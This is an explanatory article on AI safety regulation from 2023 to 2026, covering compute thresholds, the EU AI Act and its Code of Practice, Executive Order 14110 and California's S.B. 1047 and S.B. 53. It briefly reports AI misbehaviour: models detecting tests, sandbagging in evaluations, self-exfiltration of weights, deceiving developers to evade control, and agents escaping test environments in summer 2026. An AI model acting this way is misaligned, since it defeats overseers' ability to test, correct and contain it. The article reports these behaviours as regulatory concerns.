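# Pre-emptive AI safety regulation and its international spread since 2023

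## What pre-emptive AI safety rules are and how they spread

A pre-emptive AI safety rule is a legal duty that binds the developer of an AI system before the system has harmed anyone. It may require a company to test a model for dangerous abilities before release, publish a plan for handling severe risks, or tell a government that it is training a very large model. The alternative is after-the-fact liability, under which the company decides what is safe enough to release and a court or regulator makes it pay if harm follows. According to *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation in five jurisdictions, governments at first relied mostly on national strategies and voluntary guidelines, then moved towards binding law after generative AI spread at the end of 2022.

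Medicines come under both kinds of rule. A manufacturer must submit trial results to a regulator before selling a drug, and a patient injured by the drug can still sue. Medicines also illustrate a second distinction, between rules on models and rules on uses. A limit on the dose in each pill applies to the product, whoever takes it, while a rule that pilots may not fly after taking the pill applies to a use. In AI, a rule on models binds the developer of a general-purpose model, which can perform many different tasks and which other firms build into their own products. A rule on uses binds people who apply AI to a particular job, such as sorting CVs or scoring exams.

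Safety rules that apply before harm and liability that applies after it overlap in effect, because a company that fears lawsuits takes precautions early. But under liability alone, outsiders can see little of those precautions until a case reaches court. The European Union originally planned to use both. *A Comparative Perspective on AI Regulation* (Benizri, Evers and colleagues, 2023) describes a draft AI Act that required providers of high-risk systems to complete a conformity assessment, a check against the legal requirements, before putting those systems on the market. The EU also drafted two liability directives, one for defective products and one for AI. It withdrew the AI liability directive in early 2025.

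US lawyers use "preemption" in an unrelated sense, to mean a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. The Trump administration wants this kind of preemption because it considers some states' early rules a burden on industry. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the administration's legislative recommendations of March 2026 favour a light national law that would override existing and future state AI laws.

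### Training compute

A rule on models has to specify which models it covers. American legislators have mostly used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, and the figure is a total, like the miles on a car's odometer, and not a speed. A common approximation gives it as

C = 6ND

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of training tokens (the word fragments that the model learns from). The 6 comes from the training procedure. For each token, a computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to produce the model's prediction. It then performs about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

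For a model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 for its strictest duties on models, but below the 10^26 threshold common in American laws. The same model would reach 10^26 if it were trained on about 42 trillion tokens.

This calculation appeals to legislators because a developer can do it before training begins, when nobody can yet measure what the model will be able to do. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and it may be becoming a less reliable one. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment commissioned by governments, finds that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A count of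 initial training operations leaves out much of the compute used for these techniques.

### The main tools and the evidence dilemma

Most early rules draw on the same few instruments. A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks from its models. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Pre-release evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before the public can use it. In a third-party audit, an outside body checks the developer's safety claims. Incident reporting rules require developers to tell the authorities about defined kinds of failure, and New York's law sets a 72-hour deadline. Several countries also run an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, usually without power to regulate them. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute,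 and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The comparison with medicines is weakest for pre-release evaluation, because a drug cannot detect that it is in a trial. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release.

All these instruments face what has been called the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities advance quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

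### Outline of events, 2023 to 2026

Official enthusiasm for early rules has risen, fallen and risen again since 2023. In the first phase, 2023 and 2024, safety led the agenda.

- October 2023: President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which obliged developers of the largest models to report to the US government.
- November 2023: Governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit.
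- May 2024: Leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises.
- June 2024: The EU enacted the AI Act, which covers both models and uses.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed S.B. 1047, a bill that would have required developers of frontier models, the most capable of their time, to be able to shut them down.

From January 2025 to early 2026 governments turned towards growth and adoption, though several legislatures and governors carried on making rules.

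- January 2025: President Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on the first day of his second term.
- February 2025: The third international summit met in Paris as the AI Action Summit, with "safety" gone from the title.
- July 2025: The White House published America's AI Action Plan, which opens by calling for the removal of "red tape and onerous regulation".
- August 2025: The EU's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply, a year before the European Commission could enforce them.
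- September 2025: Newsom signed S.B. 53, a lighter successor to the bill he had vetoed.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, in the same month that Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws.
- January 2026: South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect.

The third phase began in spring 2026, when new capabilities and then a run of incidents brought the risks back to official attention.

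- April 2026: Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, limited its new Mythos model to selected partners, warning that it might power cyberattacks if software makers could not test their defences first, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026).
- June 2026: Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to show the government new models before release but does not oblige them to.
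- Summer 2026: AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.
- August 2026: The European Commission gained the power to investigate model providers, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.
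- September 2026: Leaders of 20 countries and the Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published on the 21st, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries.
- November 2026: In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the Governor of California proposed state safety standards, independent testing, emergency shutdown powers and authority to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own more capable successors with little or no human input.

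Much of the argument in the third phase concerns two of these events. Anthropic held Mythos back, citing the model's "large increase in capabilities" in its system card, the document that describes a model's tests. Anthropic said Mythos had by then found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities. One can read the decision as proof that a responsible company needs no law, or as a warning that public safety depended on one company's judgement. The White House briefly leaned towards the second reading. According to CSIS, officials considered a compulsory review before release, then settled on the voluntary scheme of June.

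The summer's incidents affected legislation more directly. Governor Newsom of California says there were dozens. His office is arguing for new powers, but the leaders who signed the September call described the same pattern without giving a number. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that his first response, in mid-September, was an order to state agencies that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024. The November proposals followed from that order and are not yet law. Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (2026) reports that on 1 December Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills and that he would issue a further order so that agencies could start preparing. Xavier Becerra, who has been elected to succeed him, has promised to build on the plan.

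### Executive Order 14110

Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, but it influenced most of the American laws that came after it. He based its reporting duties on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The order (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". It defined this as a broadly applicable model that performed well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its three examples were helping non-experts to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks through the automated discovery of vulnerabilities; and evading human control through deception.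 A model still met the definition if the company added safeguards to it.

A developer had to report its training activities and the security around them, as well as who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how they protected them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, a company had to report the results of any such tests it had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication. Owners of large computing clusters had to disclose the clusters' locations and computing power. The order also directed the Secretary to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models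 on their machines.

The order's reporting provisions required companies to disclose information, but not to wait for approval or pass a test before releasing a model. The order was therefore much less strict than the rules for medicines.

Biden set interim thresholds for who had to report, which applied until the Secretary of Commerce defined new ones. A model counted if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data. A computing cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, connected by a fast network, and had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full theoretical capacity, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

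State bills kept using the order's stopgap compute threshold after the order ended. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* records that a mid-2025 version of California's S.B. 53 defined a large developer by "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", which is almost exactly the order's wording. CSIS also traces the high compute thresholds in American state bills to the order. Some drafters added a cost test; the RAISE Act, as it then stood, applied only where training had cost at least $100 million. The EU set a lower threshold and included a power to designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk.

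Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the White House notified Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025). Rules made by executive order are vulnerable because a later president can end them with a signature. The federal reporting duty no longer existed when Mythos began finding thousands of vulnerabilities, a capability that Biden's definition had described in 2023. The Congressional Research Service points out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Executive Order 14409, the duty's nearest successor, has some similar tasks but leaves gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

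### How the rules travel

Rules spread through copied wording, market access and the practices of AI companies. Benizri and colleagues note that the AI Act covers any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including six American state bills, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and the Seoul commitments, and found four measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Leading developers had already promised or adopted much of this. The bills that became law resembled existing industry practice, while more demanding ones such as S.B. 1047 failed. Some of the apparent spread of regulation may therefore be the spread of industry practice that legislators later wrote into law. California's November proposals go well beyond that practice and will test whether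 stronger rules can also spread.

### The main positions

Governments and campaigners have taken six broad positions on how early to act and how hard:

- The European Union imposes binding duties on developers before release, with fines for breaking them.
- California, New York and Illinois put disclosure first: developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
- The US federal government would sooner wait for evidence of harm, and relies on voluntary testing in the meantime.
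- China makes providers of public generative AI services file with the state before launch, and supporters of licensing elsewhere also want approval to come before release.
- South Korea, Japan, India and Australia promote AI first and attach limited duties, or none specific to AI.
- Advocates of binding global rules want an international institution that can set standards and verify that countries and companies keep to them.

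## Binding duties before release: the European Union

European lawmakers hold that a company should deal with the dangers of a general-purpose model before putting it on the market, partly because of the model's place in the supply chain. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act's model rules explains that other firms can build one model into many products, which "places particular responsibilities on their providers". A provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A firm that builds a tutoring app on somebody else's model did not choose the training data and may never see the test results. A dangerous flaw in the model may carry over to every product built on it, and the developer is best placed to find it first.

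Another reason is the kind of harm involved. The Act's strictest duties concern "systemic risk". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the law, this means a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread "at scale across the value chain". The experts who drafted the Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how companies can meet their duties, listed features that make such risks worse, including harm that is permanent or that arrives faster than anyone can respond. Liability works poorly against such harm. Once thieves have copied a model's weights, for example, a court cannot retrieve them by ordering the developer to pay for the security failure.

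The drafters also make the less familiar argument that companies must start keeping records before anything goes wrong. By the time a company learns of an incident, the information that would explain it "is often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented", according to the Code's chapter on safety and security, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. This is perhaps the strongest argument for early duties, because it does not depend on any forecast about AI, and a court that assigns blame afterwards needs the same records.

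Where evidence is thin, the chapter relies on the precautionary principle, a doctrine of EU law that allows authorities to act against a serious risk before the science is settled. Companies that sign the Code agree that they should extrapolate from current trends in research and adoption when deciding which risks to look for. The EU's answer to the evidence dilemma therefore leaves much of the forecasting to the companies.

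According to CSIS, negotiators for the member states were reluctant from the start to put obligations on frontier developers. Even the strictest members of the European Parliament never considered compulsory shutdown powers like those in California's S.B. 1047. Because generative AI was so new, the negotiators settled on a few broadly worded duties and left the details to the Code.

### The two tiers

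The Act divides general-purpose models into two tiers. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The threshold is roughly the compute needed to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large dataset. The test is only a guide, because a model above the threshold may be too narrow to count and one below it may be general enough.

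Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation on matters such as the model's architecture, training data and energy use. It must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also give firms that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the content used in training. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. Providers of genuinely free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

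The upper tier is for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs there once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that line, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a law firm's edition of the rules, gives criteria for designation that include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can reach. On top of the duties above, Article 55 requires the provider to:

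- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity.

Open-source models get no exemption from these four duties.

The Commission interprets placing a model on the EU market broadly. Offering a model for download, through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) or inside a finished product counts. Internal use also counts if the company needs the model to provide a service to others or if the use affects people's rights in the EU. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before launch, so the Act may not cover a dangerous model that its developer has not yet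 marketed. Providers have until August 2027 to make models they launched before August 2025 comply.

### One model through the Code

The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation, whose training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, passes the 10^25 threshold after about 4.2 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens. Its developer can predict this from the training plan, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. The developer may argue in the notification that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply; otherwise, they apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

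If the developer has signed the Code, it must first write a safety framework and approve it internally, within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework sets out risk tiers and the safeguards the developer would need at each. It must also estimate when the developer will build a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

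The framework must also set out who inside the company is responsible for what. The Code distinguishes overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the management works. One way to comply includes assigning the monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives a detailed checklist for this part of the Code, on the view that companies most needed clarification there.

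Next the developer identifies the risks. Every signatory must examine four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

It must also look for other risks, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.

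The developer then evaluates the model. When testing for cyberattack risk, testers must work at least as hard to draw out the model's abilities as a plausible attacker would, for instance by fine-tuning it or giving it software tools. They must also reduce the chance that the model deceives them by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging). They should have access to a version with as few safeguards as possible, and the drafters consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless one of two exemptions applies. The developer uses all this to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability distribution or a verbal rating such as "moderate".

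The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable. It compares the results with its own risk tiers, which must be defined by measurable capabilities and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. For cyberattacks, a model might reach one tier if it can exploit known software flaws and the next if it can find unknown flaws without help. The developer must leave a safety margin in case the tests missed something, the model improves later or users get around the safeguards. If it finds the risk acceptable, it may proceed without the AI Office's prior agreement.

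If the risk is too high, the developer must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and go through the process again. It might filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests or open it only to vetted users, much as Anthropic did with Mythos. The developer must also protect the weights from theft. Under the Code, it must at least plan for outside attackers equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The Code sets no comparable benchmark for state-backed hackers, though a developer has to consider any attacker it expects. Security plans must also cover insiders, including an AI model that tries to copy out its own weights.

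The developer should give the AI Office a model report by the time of release. The report justifies the developer's decision to release the model and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It also includes the evaluation results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports by outside evaluators. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version without delay, so the public may be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees the complete evidence. The developer generally has to update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

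The duties continue after release. The developer must monitor how people use the model and give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to it, again unless the model is no riskier than an approved predecessor. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. If something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

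| Serious incident to which the model contributed, directly or indirectly | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or the model copying them out itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

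Each period starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the event. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response, and the root-cause analysis can come later. The company then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Near misses have no deadline of their own, but the company may have to revise its model report after one.

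A firm that later fine-tunes this model would itself become a provider only if it used more than a third of the original compute (here, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP), and hardly any customer would use close to that much.

### Who signed, and what signing changes

The Commission wanted every provider to sign. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, who recommended the Code as "a clear, collaborative route to compliance". By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, saying it "supports AI safety", as The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reported.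 xAI must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either. Not signing does not exempt these companies from the AI Act, because the duties come from the Act and the Code is only one way to meet them.

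Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the European Commission will focus on checking that they follow it. They can withdraw at any time. A company that has not signed must devise and justify its own measures. The Commission's *General FAQ* on signing suggests a gap analysis comparing those measures with the Code's. Companies that have not signed may also receive more requests for information and access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about how they work.

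Following the Code gives companies weaker legal protection than complying with a harmonised standard, a European standard written at the Commission's request. Under the Act, companies that comply with a harmonised standard receive a presumption of conformity, which means the regulator starts from the assumption that they obey the parts of the law that the standard covers. The Code does not carry that presumption. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, a law firm's briefing, warns clients that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

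Bertuzzi reported that the US administration nevertheless accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the voluntary Code. Meta's refusal shows that a large company could decline, but the prospect of closer scrutiny does put pressure on companies to sign, which supporters consider a strength. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, called the Code "a powerful incentive" for developers to adopt safer practices.

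### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had four main powers over providers, described here as they stood after the Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026.

Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to establish compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

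Under Article 93, the Commission can request mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate", even without an evaluation. If a provider offers commitments during talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

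A provider that ignores a request from the Commission can be fined under *Article 101*. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so one that sells €20 billion a year could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, for refusing access to a model, or for supplying misleading information. Refusing an information request is punishable on its own, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount. The company has a right to be heard first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

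*The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the European Commission, describes technical talks with providers as the first step it prefers, with formal powers held in reserve. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents.

### Who checks the developer's claims

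The requirement for outside evaluation caused some of the sharpest disagreement over the Code. CSIS reports that industry thought it went beyond the Act. The Act's wording gives this view some support, because Article 55 requires a provider to evaluate its model but does not specify who should carry out the tests, so an internal team could do it.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework". He had helped lead the drafting of the Code and was defending his own work, but the conflict of interest he describes is real, because a developer that finds its model too dangerous has to delay a product. The Code is also voluntary, so a company that thinks it too demanding can prove compliance in another way. That answers the charge that the drafters rewrote the law, although companies outside the Code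 face extra scrutiny, which makes the choice less free in practice.

The exemptions affect the outcome more than the principle does. A developer can skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, most of its effort goes into Opus. This seems sensible because repeating every test on a weaker model would reveal little.

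The definition of a reference model is looser than the example suggests. It includes any model that reached the market before the Code was published in July 2025, even one that never went through the Code's process, if the company knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The harm from this looseness is limited, because the new model must not score materially higher than the reference model on tests of general or dangerous abilities. A model that advances the frontier should therefore not qualify.

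The other exemption could prove larger. It applies when a developer has looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and has failed to appoint any. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) states that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. The Forum represents the developers and so has an interest in the question, but if it is right, some searches will fail. When that happens, the developer still judges the risk itself but must treat the missing evaluation as an added uncertainty.

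Other critics think the Code trusts companies too much. In November 2026 three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders with support from two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they argued that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, such as those about compute use and evaluation results.

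Under the Code, the developer defines the risk tiers, runs most of the tests, sets the safety margin and decides whether to release the model. The law firm Latham & Watkins found that the Code left the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear, so whether its precise deadlines apply depends partly on the developer's own view of what it has to report.

Defenders can argue that a declaration under the Act is riskier to falsify than a voluntary promise. The AI Office receives samples of the raw test results, can ask for more, and can have its own experts test the model. Misleading answers can themselves bring a fine. This argument holds only if the office has enough skilled staff to check the declarations.

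In a statement of July 2025, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter praised the AI Office's existing staff but backed a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the full team implementing the Act to 200. They also complained that nobody at the office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute had hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching candidates directly, paying well above normal government rates and recruiting quickly. The chairs warned that much of the available talent would go there unless the Commission did the same. They had written the chapter assuming it would cover only 5 to 15 companies, and feared that the compute threshold would bring in hundreds of models within a few years.

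## Disclosure first: California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have chosen a lighter approach than the EU's. They make the largest developers disclose their safety measures and keep to them, but the companies decide what those measures are. Supporters think legislators do not yet know enough to write detailed rules. They want the law to reveal information that only the companies hold, so that legislators can use it to write later and perhaps stricter rules.

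The fullest argument for disclosure is in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by a group of academics whom Governor Newsom asked for advice in September 2024. The report first considers what should count as evidence. Medical policy can often rely on randomised trials, but the science of testing AI models is too immature for that. The report therefore says policymakers should use simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies as well as observed harms. On this view, a government can act before a disaster happens if it has more than speculation to go on.

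The group also found that developers disclose too little about matters such as training data, security and pre-release testing. It recommended laws that would require developers to publish this information, protect whistleblowers and outside testers, and create a system for reporting harm after release. It called this approach "trust but verify", because the law would use the expertise of companies, which know their models best, but have somebody independent check their claims.

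*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, presents California's S.B. 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma. A disclosure law can take effect before the evidence is available, and it commits the state to few technical judgements that might turn out wrong. The report recommends that California go further by building up its capacity to assess models, making sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and preparing for recursive self-improvement. Some of the writers are close to the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the California Report, has since joined Anthropic, and another writer now works for the state agency that receives the incident reports.

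### S.B. 1047 and the veto

California first tried something much stronger than disclosure. State Senator Scott Wiener's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol and build in a way to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy under its control.

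The bill required the developer to assess, before release, whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer also had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The bill banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Unlike the disclosure laws that followed, it would therefore have let the state's Attorney General challenge a release in court even if the company had followed its own protocol.

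The bill would also have regulated companies that rent out computing power. When a customer bought enough to train a covered model, the company would have had to establish who the customer was, how it was paying and whether it meant to train such a model. The company would also have needed the ability to shut down the customer's machines. Independent audits would have started in January 2026, and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the thresholds. A developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have faced a penalty of 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

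OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that it would "threaten growth, slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of California, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. The governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024, mostly for different reasons. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger, since smaller, specialised models might be just as harmful. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, even when it was not used in a risky setting. But he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and asked for rules informed by empirical analysis of how AI was developing. Wiener called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations",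 according to GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*.

Newsom had objected to size thresholds, but the law he signed exactly a year later uses the same figure of 10^26 operations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. His objection to prescribing safety measures based on little evidence had far more influence on the new bill.

### What S.B. 53 requires

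Wiener's second bill kept the published safety plan, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. It dropped the release ban, the shutdown requirement, the duties on compute providers, the audits and the new board. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 version, called the bill a "light-touch approach" that set no particular standards for developers' plans.

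The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) done after initial training. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has additional obligations.

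A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it:

- sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and decides whether a model has reached them;
- reduces the risks and reviews them before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company;
- uses outside assessors;
- protects unreleased weights from theft;
- responds to serious incidents;
- manages risks from its own internal use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight.

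The company must then comply with its framework, so promises that were voluntary become enforceable once included. This is the main way the law constrains what developers do. A developer can still weaken a promise, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

The framework must cover only "catastrophic risk". California defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition leaves out most of the harms that AI causes now, such as fraud against individuals or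 biased hiring.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with basic facts about a new frontier model, such as its intended uses and restrictions, by the time it releases the model. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information meets the requirement.

Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. California goes further here than the EU, whose AI Act may not cover a model that its developer has not yet put on the market.

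Under California's S.B. 53, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, a condition that was not in the July 2025 version of the bill. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice are asked to report a theft within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

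The same problem arises with AI agents that break out of a test environment and into an outside platform, as some did in summer 2026. If nobody is hurt and the damage is not catastrophic, the developer has to report the escape only if the model used deception to defeat the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. S.B. 1047 would have required reports of escaped weights and critical failures of technical controls whenever they demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. This is a serious gap in a law meant to gather evidence, because near misses can reveal risks without a catastrophe.

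Whistleblower protection also became narrower. S.B. 1047 covered all of a developer's employees and many contractors, while S.B. 53 covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Everyone else must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

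Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which applies only to large developers and is at most $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the Act sets no fine if they don't.

S.B. 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The text gives no start date, but GovBuddy's *SB 53* explains that most California bills take effect on the first day of the year after the governor signs them. The 1 January 2027 date in the text applies to state agencies. From then on, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies, and the Department of Technology must advise whether to update the law's definitions.

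### The New York and Illinois versions

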